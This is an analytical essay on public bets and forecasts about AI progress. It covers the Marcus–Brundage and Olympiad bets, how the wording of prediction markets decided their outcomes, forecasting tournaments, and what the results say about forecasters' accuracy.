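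Marcus is right about the guidance, and it probably disqualifies the Riemann proof under the bet's wording. An expert who chooses the approach and leads the AI to the right setting has more than "little" involvement. His point about Lean matters less, because the terms do not forbid tools and human scientists use instruments too. A discovery in one field also does not have to help in another to satisfy this task, though the judges may consider how general the system is.

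Marcus also described the proof as hardly elegant, at 250,000 pages. According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge admitted the next day that the page count was a joke, and the real figure was about 60,000. A version with 76,000 lines of Lean appeared on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed it. Marcus also said that, as far as he had heard, the proof introduced no new techniques, but Alpöge mentions "simple, new, Fourier-analytic ideas". Still, Landymore has a point that few mathematicians could read the proof when it came out, and a discovery that people do not yet understand can hardly have shifted their paradigm.

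Another result from the same autumn fits the wording better. In 3-SAT, the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. Trying every choice takes 2*ⁿ* steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that any method would need at least 2^(*cn*) steps, for some constant *c* above zero. In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. Anthropic's algorithm takes 2^(*o*(*n*)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than *n*. According to the company's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on October 16 with no human input.

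The 3-SAT algorithm is therefore stronger evidence for Brundage than the more famous proof. Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so proving it confirmed what they expected. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was a standard assumption behind many results about the difficulty of other problems. Those results have now lost that support, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). This is close to what people usually mean by a paradigm shift. Marcus's objection about guidance is also much weaker here, unless the judges count choosing the problem as involvement.

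The judges would still have to decide whether mathematics is science. There is no Nobel Prize for mathematics or computer science, and many people use "scientific discovery" only for facts about the physical world. But "Nobel-caliber" describes how good a discovery is and does not require it to be eligible for the prize. Marcus and Brundage also excluded tasks that require physical action. If mathematics does not count either, an AI has to make its discovery through theory or from data that people have already collected, which seems narrower than they intended. One reader suggested AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, as an example of what might count. But the Nobel Prize for that work went to people who had designed the program and chosen its goal.

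The case for counting the 3-SAT algorithm is somewhat stronger than the case against, but a reasonable panel could reject the algorithm. The table shows how much depends on this decision. Its figures are based on the same 30% chance for books and for screenplays, and on the assumptions that all the tasks are independent and that no other discovery would satisfy the judges.

| Chance of each of the seven easier tasks | Brundage's chance if the judges accept a mathematical discovery | His chance if they reject it |
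|---|---|---|
| 95% | 83% | 38% |
| 85% | 54% | 20% |

The lower row may be more realistic, because those seven tasks include bug-free code and a perfect score on 20 papers. Even the best case is below the 91% Brundage needs to break even.

### What do Marcus and the forecasters expect?

The day after making the bet, Marcus predicted with high confidence in *25 AI Predictions for 2025* that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025. He said he would not be shocked if AI could do none of them reliably. In September 2025, a market listed on the Manifold page *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications* gave a 28% chance that an AI would do more than four that year. At the end of the year, Marcus counted his prediction as correct, and *2025 in AI predictions* also rated it correct. Marcus also wrote that AGI would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

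Forecasts for the bet itself also favored Marcus at first. In January 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* showed an 83% chance that Marcus would win, based on 54 forecasters. Related questions on the same page showed a 99% chance that AI would reliably answer questions about novels before 2030, and a 90% chance that it would convert arbitrary proofs by then. Forecasters therefore expected AI to manage some of the tasks eventually, but doubted that it could do eight by the end of 2027.

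The 83% figure is now weak evidence of who will win, because forecasters have since underestimated AI. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. People with excellent records at predicting world events underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

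The Riemann hypothesis is an extreme case. In July, the expected date of a proof on Metaculus was in the 2040s, and a week before Alpöge's announcement it was 2035. Mowshowitz cautions that many forecasters do not keep their entries up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026.

Traders then moved the other way, and within a week they had raised the price on a real-money prediction market for someone settling P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50%. P versus NP asks whether every problem whose answers are easy to check is also easy to solve, and the market has the same deadline as the bet. Mowshowitz thought the old price was too low but called the jump an overreaction. If an AI settled the question by itself, the judges would find it much harder to dismiss the discovery as too unimportant, but they would still have to decide whether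 it was science.

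## How far did the wording of the bets decide their results?

Yudkowsky won his bet when two AI systems reached a gold-medal score at the 2025 Olympiad, but someone who had made nearly the same prediction under different rules could have lost. At least eight prediction markets and forecasting questions covered AI and the Olympiad, and their rules differed on what should count. Because they all concerned the same achievement, comparing them shows how much the wording mattered.

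### One event, eight sets of rules

Shortly before the contest, the market on the bet itself, *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, stood at 45%. A similar Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, stood at 44%. The second question counted only the 2025 contest, required a report within a month, and accepted proofs in ordinary or formal language. Neither question required the developer to release anything.

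At about the same time, Manifold's *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal* stood at only 12%. The main difference was that the developer had to release the model, or describe it in detail in a paper, before the contest. Almost any AI that met this rule would also have met the looser one, so the two prices imply a chance that a gold-winning model would already be public:

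12% ÷ 44% ≈ 27%

Only nine people had traded on the stricter question, so its price is a rough estimate of the probability. Still, one extra condition lowered the probability by a factor of more than three, while Christiano's and Yudkowsky's forecasts differed only by a factor of two.

Other questions were strict in different ways. Manifold's *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) required that some outsiders be able to use the model before the contest. Manifold's *Will an AI score 1st place on International Math Olympiad (IMO) 2025?* required the AI to match the best student. For Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), forecasters predicted a date instead of giving a probability.

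Two real-money markets relied on outside bodies to determine their results. Kalshi's *AI wins IMO gold medal this year?* required verification from the committee of the IMO Grand Challenge and from XTX Markets, a trading firm that funds a prize for open mathematical AI. Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* records the trades on a Polymarket contract that relied on the same challenge and prize. The contract drew 929 traders and about $1 million in trades.

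| Question | Distinctive rule | Forecast shortly before the contest | Did the July 2025 scores satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market on the bet | Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledges success | 45% | Yes |
| Manifold, gold in 2025 | Someone reports the result within a month | 44% | Yes |
| Manifold, published model | Developer publishes the model before the contest | 12% | No |
| Manifold, accessible model | Some outsiders can use the model before the contest | — | No |
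| Manifold, first place | AI scores at least as high as the best student | — | No |
| Metaculus | The AI is open source | August 2026 (expected date) | No |
| Kalshi | Grand Challenge committee and XTX Markets verify it | — | Probably not |
| Polymarket | AI wins the Grand Challenge or the XTX prize | — | Probably not |

The scores clearly met two of the eight sets of rules and clearly failed four. They probably also failed the two that had real money at stake, because neither winning model was open source. Yes shares in the Polymarket contract last traded at a tenth of a cent, so a trader who had correctly predicted the gold medal and bought Yes would have lost almost the whole stake by holding on.

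Prices from different months are harder to compare. Manifold's price for gold in 2025 fell 25 points from 69% earlier that year, with no change in the rules. While it was still around 70%, a trader noted that the real-money markets were near 30%. Another suggested that those markets were probably about open-source AI. The wording may not explain the whole gap, since people who bet real money may also behave differently.

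The result of the image bet depended less on its wording. GPT-4o drew all five scenes on its first try, so Alexander would have won even under a stricter rule about attempts. The grading mainly affected when he won.

### Ability or public release

Yudkowsky gained by refusing the Grand Challenge's open-source rule. azsantosk gained in the same way in a smaller bet, staking $500 on conditions similar to Metaculus's but without the requirement for open-source code. Because of that one change, azsantosk apparently won the bet with the July scores, while the Metaculus question stayed open. Metaculus forecasters expected an open-source model to win gold about a year after the closed models succeeded.

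Betting on ability alone requires outsiders to trust that the developer did not adjust the model after seeing the problems. The creator of the Manifold question about gold in 2025 explained in the comments that ruling this out would require an open model, and most models are closed. The creator accepted some risk of cheating because stricter rules would have excluded announcements like DeepMind's in 2024, which the creator wanted the question to cover if they met the time limits.

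A public model doesn't remove the risk. Soon after the contest, a paper reported solving the problems with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which anyone could use, and scaffolding, which is extra software that controls how a model works through a task. A trader on Manifold pointed out that the model had been given small hints for problems 1 and 2, and that the paper did not seem to mention time limits.

The creator of the Manifold question about accessible models did not count this work and resolved the question to No on July 29. By then researchers could look up the solutions, and they might put hints in their prompts. In the extreme case, they could paste in a solution and ask the model to repeat it. The creator offered to pay Yes bettors twice their lost winnings if someone found a prompting method that won gold with those models in 2025 and did about as well on the 2026 problems. A method that contains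 hints about one year's problems should fail on the next year's, so this is a sensible test. Bettors who insist on a public model should therefore also fix the prompts and scaffolding in advance.

### A fixed test or a judge's discretion

A bet with a fixed rule can be settled wrongly when events take an unexpected form. The Polymarket contract named the Grand Challenge as the source that would confirm an AI gold medal, but the medal came from systems outside that contest. Polymarket later offered a contract for 2026 that relied on the Grand Challenge again. Orrery's *The market moved* reports a price of 57 cents on a volume of only about $60. The price is nearly meaningless with so little trading, but the wording could lead to the same mistake.

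Judges can rule on cases that a bet's wording did not foresee, but traders then have to predict the judges as well as the AI. In the comments on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, someone asked Yudkowsky how likely he was to rule on the question at all, especially in unclear cases, such as a gold medal with no record of the computing time spent on each problem. He replied that he and Christiano would probably work out how the bet had settled and, he hoped, write it up. Another trader worried that one of them might say in December that the top laboratories had the ability internally but that the demonstrations might be contaminated. Acknowledgement from either man was enough for the market to resolve Yes, which made that outcome slightly easier to reach.

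A fixed test can also be invalid, meaning that it doesn't measure what people use it to measure. FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, checks only the final answer, so a model can score points when two errors cancel out. In spring 2025, traders on Manifold noticed that leading models did well on such tests but scored under 5% on the USA Mathematical Olympiad, where graders read the whole proof. Automatic marking would have prevented disputes about the Olympiad bet, but it would have tested a different skill. Agreement on better tests is still limited, and Frieder (2025) described evaluation standards in AI mathematics as sparse in *AIMO Remarks*.

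The image bet left room for judgment, which helped Alexander when he graded the first pictures himself, and then helped Vitor when independent raters disagreed. Naming Gwern in advance was a good precaution, but it would have worked better if Alexander had consulted him before announcing a win.

Long Bets is a public betting website that opened in 2002. According to the Long Now Foundation's *The Rules of Long Bets*, the bettors settle a bet themselves if both are alive and agree on who won. Otherwise the foundation decides. Bettors must use their real names and explain in writing why the subject matters and why they expect to be right. When the bet ends, the public can compare those arguments with what happened.

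This last rule would have improved most of the bets on AI, but the site's other rules are less helpful. Long Bets requires a term of at least two years and a stake of at least $200 from each side, and it allows only even odds and a complete win or loss. It would have accepted none of the three main bets in their original form. Alexander and Vitor staked $100 each, Brundage gave ten-to-one odds, and Christiano and Yudkowsky staked no money on their Olympiad bet. Even odds would also have prevented the Olympiad bet, because Christiano and Yudkowsky both thought a gold medal less than 50% likely and would have wanted the same side.

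Gwern argued in a comment reproduced in *Long Bets by Confidence Level* that the Long Bets site's even-odds rule "sabotages" all of its goals. His objection is convincing for bets on AI, where people often disagree about how unlikely something is. He also wrote, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, that the site never really caught on, partly because it was almost unusable for several years.

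### Published or secret test items

Alexander published his five prompts three years in advance, which let everyone see what the bet required but also let developers train on the prompts, deliberately or by accident. Early publication may have helped him, though probably only a little, since GPT-4o also drew most of the new scenes that readers tried.

Contamination can become a concern soon after a contest, as it did with the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, held on March 19 and 20. On April 2, Gemini 2.5 scored about 25% on the problems, far above the earlier models' 5%. A trader on Manifold questioned the comparison because the earlier models had come out before the problems. The newer model might have been better, or it might have seen the solutions. Google's gold-medal score on new problems in July makes a real improvement more likely, but nobody could have known this from the April score.

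A question can also resolve sooner if it allows old problems. *When will an AI win a Gold Medal in the International Olympiad* (qumeric, 2022), a forecasting question about informatics, resolved on February 3, 2025. This was before that year's contest, so a result on an earlier contest must have been enough. Christiano accepted only an AI built before the contest it was tested on, so he had to wait until July.

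New Olympiad problems can still resemble old ones. Under azsantosk's post, one commenter guessed that someone who had read every published Olympiad problem would find at least a couple of familiar ones in each new contest. azsantosk replied that gold medalists had often read dozens of problem books themselves, and that a familiar problem might still take a lot of reasoning. A competition to find the published problems most similar to each new one, suggested in the same exchange, would be a good way to check how close the resemblance is.

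Secrecy also has a drawback, because bettors can't check how hard a test is if they haven't seen it. This helped Yudkowsky in 2025, when, as Epoch AI noted, only one of the six problems was harder than those AI had already solved. A set of secret problems with agreed difficulty ratings would have been more informative than a single contest.

### One task or a threshold across many

The result of a bet on one task depends heavily on how hard that task happens to be, and the third problem in 2025 was unusually easy. Betting on several tasks reduces this luck, but the number of tasks the AI must complete can then decide the winner. For example, an AI with an independent 80% chance of doing each of ten tasks has about a 68% chance of doing at least eight, but only an 11% chance of doing all ten.

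| Tasks required | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| At least 6 of 10 | 97% |
| At least 8 of 10 | 68% |
| All 10 | 11% |

Marcus benefits from the high threshold in his bet with Brundage, while Barnett and Besiroglu's opponents benefited from a low one, since they needed only two of seven events. The thresholds were fair because the sides in each bet knew them when they agreed, but observers should take them into account when interpreting the results.

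More tasks also mean more decisions for the judges, and if several tasks on a list are hard, the result may depend on those alone. The bettors could avoid much of these problems by publishing a probability for each task and scoring the tasks separately. Observers would then learn something from every task, even if money changed hands only once. Scores on similar tasks would still give some of the same information.

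### Can opponents choose a better question together?

Even a well-worded question is of little use if it has little to do with the disagreement. Researchers sometimes address this through adversarial collaboration, in which people on opposing sides design a test together before they know the result. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a study of 22 participants in which the people concerned about AI gave a 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, while the skeptics of this risk, mostly forecasters with excellent records, gave 0.12%.

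The participants looked for questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their beliefs the most. By the study's estimate, the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of roughly 20. Neither group moved much toward the other during the study. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already warned that short-term substitutes for long-term outcomes are hard to find.

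The 5% figure does not apply directly to bets about scaling, which concern nearer and more measurable events. But the study suggests that searching harder for a question would not have settled Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument. It also supports stating in advance what each result would mean, which Christiano did for a gold medal and Yudkowsky did not. Before the 2025 contest, Epoch AI did something similar in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, which distinguishes results that might generate hype from results that would show something new.

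### Turning "AI cannot really reason" into a bet

The claim that "AI cannot really reason" is too vague to bet on, because a skeptic can dismiss any success as not real reasoning. A trader on the market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* mentioned a more specific version. Apple researchers had created variants of GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and concluded that language models were doing sophisticated pattern matching and could not reason mathematically. This suggests a testable prediction that an AI will do worse on a familiar puzzle after someone changes details that should not matter.

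| Decision | Possible wording | What it adds | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability or release | The developer may keep the model private, but an outsider runs it | The strongest models can take part | Developers have to cooperate |
| Test or judge | Each puzzle has one answer, which a computer checks | Bettors can't argue about grades | Lucky guesses count, and nobody grades the reasoning |
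| Published or secret | Puzzle writers secretly alter 200 published puzzles | The model can't have memorized the new versions | Bettors can't check the changes beforehand |
| One task or many | The 200 puzzles come equally from five subjects | One odd subject can't decide the bet | The total may hide a weakness in one subject |

The bet might read: "In December 2028, an independent tester will give the strongest available AI 200 published puzzles and a secret variant of each. The skeptic wins if the AI's score on the variants is at least ten percentage points lower than its score on the originals." Each variant would have different names and numbers and some added irrelevant facts. The puzzles should be harder than the school problems in GSM8K, since AI systems had perfect Olympiad scores by 2026 and would probably solve either version of those.

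Luck can decide the bet if the test has too few puzzles. Suppose the AI has a 90% chance of solving each puzzle, whether original or variant, independently of the others. With 20 pairs, it would still do at least ten percentage points worse on the variants about one time in five, and the skeptic would win. With 200 pairs, this would happen less than once in a thousand tests.

The variants might also simply be harder. Before the test, the organizers could give both versions to people who have seen neither and discard any pair whose variant they find much harder. The remaining gap between the AI's scores on the two versions would then measure how much it depends on familiar wording, which is narrower than reasoning ability. That gap would not show whether the AI can plan a month of research or notice that a question rests on a false assumption. A skeptic who cares mainly about those abilities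 should refuse this bet and propose a different test.

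## Do the results show that one side forecasts better?

By December 2026, six of the main public bets on the pace of AI had a winner, and each time it was the person who expected faster progress. Yudkowsky won on the Olympiad, Alexander won on image generation, and azsantosk apparently won a second Olympiad bet. Tomás B. and Nathan Helm-Burger beat Barnett and Besiroglu, and Daniel beat Cole. If each bet had been a fair coin toss, the chance of all six going this way would have been

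0.5⁶ = 1/64 ≈ 1.6%

Vitor and Cole also admitted that they had been too pessimistic. This is the simplest argument that people who expect fast progress forecast better. It is a weaker argument that scaling proponents do, because Yudkowsky beat Christiano, whose view was closer to theirs.

### Why the tally overstates the evidence

Several of these bets measured nearly the same thing. The same scores at the 2025 Olympiad settled the bets that Yudkowsky and azsantosk won. Tomás B. and Helm-Burger bet on a single list of seven events, which included a gold medal at the Olympiad. Barnett conceded mainly because of another mathematics test. A reader might therefore count only three results, one for mathematics, one for images and one for METR's time horizons. If each were a coin toss, a given side would win all three one time in eight, which is not unusual. Even these three may not be independent,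 since better language models contributed to all of them.

Counting results before all the bets have ended also favors the side that expects fast progress. Most of these bets are about whether something will happen by a deadline. The believer wins as soon as it happens, but the skeptic has to wait for the deadline. Suppose two people make ten bets about the next ten years, and one event happens in each of years two, four, six, eight and ten, while the other five never happen. After five years the believer leads two to zero, though the final score will be five to five. This problem doesn't affect Yudkowsky's and Alexander's wins, because their bets ran to the end of the agreed period. It matters more for the open bets on the economy, such as Moll's and Caplan's.

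Bettors also look for the questions on which they disagree most, and a large disagreement may only mean that one of them has made a mistake, as Christiano did about the medal cutoffs. The tally excludes offers that nobody accepted, such as the one Marcus would almost certainly have won against Musk.

Choosing forecasts differently gives the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026, only one of the five settled predictions had come true, the Olympiad gold medal. The other four were that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021, that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and famous people's boldest claims are probably less accurate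 than most. But people who make extravagant predictions often decline to bet on them, as Musk did, so a tally of bets leaves out many failed forecasts of fast progress.

### Christiano's eight bets

In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better. A few months earlier, when he still gave a gold medal a 4% chance, he had roughly worked out what such a portfolio could show by imagining eight similar bets, with himself at 4% on each and Yudkowsky at 12%.

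If none of the eight events happens, the Bayes factor in Christiano's favor is

(0.96 ÷ 0.88)⁸ ≈ 2.0

If exactly one happens, the factor in Yudkowsky's favor is

(0.12 ÷ 0.04) × (0.88 ÷ 0.96)⁷ ≈ 1.6

Christiano's rough figure for this second case was 1.5. The table also shows how likely each result would be if the events are independent.

| Events that happen | Chance by Christiano's figures | Chance by Yudkowsky's figures | Bayes factor |
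|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 36% | 2.0 for Christiano |
| One | 24% | 39% | 1.6 for Yudkowsky |
| Two | 4% | 19% | 5.3 for Yudkowsky |

After eight bets, an observer who began undecided would be 67% confident in Christiano's figures if none of the events happened, and 62% confident in Yudkowsky's if one did. The most likely outcomes would therefore leave the question open. Each bet provides less than a tenth of a bit of information on average. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the observer would need about 54 such bets if Yudkowsky's figures were right and about 76 if Christiano's were. If all eight events depended on the same breakthrough, they would tend to happen or fail together, and the eight bets would provide little more evidence than one.

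Yudkowsky's one bit from the actual Olympiad bet would make an undecided observer 67% confident in his number, but it says less about his theory of AI. Suppose the person with the better theory gives the better number 60% of the time. If Yudkowsky's theory is better, the chance of a gold medal is

0.6 × 16% + 0.4 × 8% = 12.8%

If Christiano's is better, it is

0.4 × 16% + 0.6 × 8% = 11.2%

The Bayes factor is then only 1.14, and the gold medal raises the observer's probability from 50% to 53%. Christiano expected small changes like this. In the comments he told Yudkowsky that worldviews don't "usually get falsified so much as modestly undermined".

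### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Tournaments provide better evidence than bets because many people answer the same questions, which the organizers choose. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting near-term events. They answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another.

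By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities they gave to the actual results on four tests. QuALITY tests whether a model can answer questions about long texts.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Bayes factor for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
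| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

Multiplying the four factors gives about 65, or 6 bits, in favor of the experts. This assumes the results were independent, but all four depended on better language models, so the real advantage was smaller. Christiano lost the Olympiad bet, but his 8% forecast was about the same as the experts' and more than three times the superforecasters'. Yudkowsky's 16% was more accurate than all three.

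Over the full set of 38 questions, however, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Experts had also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram. Superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts may simply be optimistic about their own fields, which makes their forecasts more accurate when a field moves quickly and less accurate when it does not.

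Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions were about rare events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy a good deal, but the median still did no better than extending the trend.

### Steinhardt's contest

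Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley whose group had created the MATH test, started a contest in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best scores on four AI tests as of June 30 each year from 2022 to 2025. Each question had a $5,000 prize pool, and forecasters gave a range of probabilities as well as a best guess.

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reported the first results. Forecasters had predicted a top score of 12.7% on MATH and the best model scored 50.3%. On MMLU, they had predicted 57.1% and the best score was about 68%. Both results were at the upper limit of what the forecasters had thought possible. They had not expected a MATH score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that forecast surprisingly optimistic.

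Google published the 50.3% result on the day of the deadline, so the forecast would have looked much better a day earlier. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range forecasters could enter. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a good record and a particular interest in AI. Its members had no such limit, but they gave only about a 25% chance that the score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

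Researchers in the field were no better at forecasting. Alexander Wei, who was one of Steinhardt's doctoral students in 2021 and later led OpenAI's Olympiad project, predicted a MATH score of 30% by July 2025 and thought everyone else was too optimistic.

Forecasters overestimated progress on one of the four tests, which measured robustness, or how well a model recognizes pictures that someone has subtly altered to fool it. This test was the closest to Marcus's complaint about unfamiliar cases, so the 2022 results gave some support to both camps, though the forecasting errors on MATH and MMLU were much larger.

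Some forecasters improved the following year. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own predictions for June 2023, and both results fell near the middle of his ranges. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he ranked himself about equal to the Metaculus community, followed by the AI experts from the persuasion tournament, its superforecasters, and the Hypermind forecasters. The ranking was partly provisional, because the tournament had asked about 2024 and Steinhardt had to use newer Metaculus forecasts in place of results. Still, it suggests that people who follow AI closely can learn to forecast test scores a year ahead. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends more contests of this kind, with questions that resolve in six to 24 months, because nobody can yet score forecasts of AGI itself.

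### Recent surveys

By 2025, people who followed AI closely no longer underestimated how well it would do on every test. The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast AI progress that year. Most were fairly new to the field, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

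| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 equals a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% with OpenAI's o3 | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55%, then 71.7% with o3 | 88% | 80.9% |
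| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

Forecasters were almost exactly right on two tests, too low on two and too high on one. They underestimated revenue the most. The $4.7 billion figure they started from was partly out of date, but Epoch AI calculated that a current figure would have removed only a small part of the error.

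In the survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 predicted the next year's scores about as accurately as people who expected this later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few committed skeptics took part, so the results don't indicate how well they would have done.

Other forecasts have overestimated progress. Metaculus forecasters were 90% confident that the image bet would end in 2023. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* mentions a July 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions that found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. Most of the large underestimates came later and concerned language models.

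The latest example is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute published in 2000. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one of these problems, or substantially help to, by 2040. Claude did so in November 2026. The experts had thought this more likely than not, so their main error was about the date. Spreading the 60% evenly over 2026 to 2040 would give 2026 only a 4% chance.

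Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is stricter, because it requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. Alpöge guided Claude, so their proof doesn't meet those conditions. The median date from 17 forecasters is December 2035.

### Faster progress, scale and general intelligence

People often use the bets to support three separate claims: that progress was faster than most people expected, that scale alone caused it, and that current methods will lead to general intelligence.

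The bets directly test only the claim about speed, and they support it. The tournaments support it much more strongly for mathematics and language. The claim is weaker for robustness and SWE-bench, where forecasters overestimated progress.

Neither of the two main settled bets tested whether scale alone was enough, because both counted results achieved by any method. Steinhardt's review of his 2023 forecasts is more useful, because he had listed possible sources of improvement in advance. The best MATH score had risen by about 18 percentage points in a year, and he attributed about six of those points to a larger and better-trained model. He guessed that another eight came from training the model on step-by-step solutions, which its developers had done only to make the format consistent. On MMLU, most of the gain came from scaling up. Scale therefore contributed more on some tests than on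 others, and forecasters could predict a score well while being partly wrong about its cause.

The bets are even weaker evidence about whether current methods lead to general intelligence, because an AI could win an Olympiad medal whether progress continues to that point or stalls soon afterward. The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions and their views on long-term risks, so a good short-term record gives little reason to trust someone's view of the distant future.

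A more relevant question remaining in the tournament is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A yes would favor the experts by a factor of 9, while a no would favor the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09.

Experts' longer-term views have changed little so far. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey of the panel that had forecast the Millennium problems. The median expert expected AGI by 2050, and the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" had grown from 38% to 53%. The survey came before the autumn's mathematical results.

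Yudkowsky goes further in a post that Mowshowitz quotes, arguing that the methods behind the Riemann proof should make AI very good at any task with a definite test, including improving AI. The proof supports this only for tasks with similarly clear tests, which much ordinary work lacks.

### Test scores and useful work

Skeptics can therefore reply that the bets measured the wrong thing. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, said that models are becoming more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful only at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges faster than it discharges. He was discussing self-driving cars, which need approval city by city even when the technology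 works.

Regulation doesn't explain the whole gap. In *Remote Labor Index* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues gave AI agents real freelance projects and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025, three months after two AI systems reached gold level at the Olympiad, the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. At that point, the skeptics were right that success on a famous test did not mean an AI could do a job.

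The gap has since narrowed quickly. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, about 16 times the best score of 13 months earlier. It still fell short on almost three projects in five, so a client would have to check all its work. A skeptic can fairly call such a system unreliable, but the rise makes it harder to argue that progress on tests does not carry over to paid work.

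The revenue figures are also evidence against the view that AI is impressive but not useful, since customers in 2025 were paying almost twice as much as a fairly optimistic group had predicted. But people will pay for a tool that saves them time even if they have to correct its mistakes, so high revenue is compatible with the unreliability Marcus describes.
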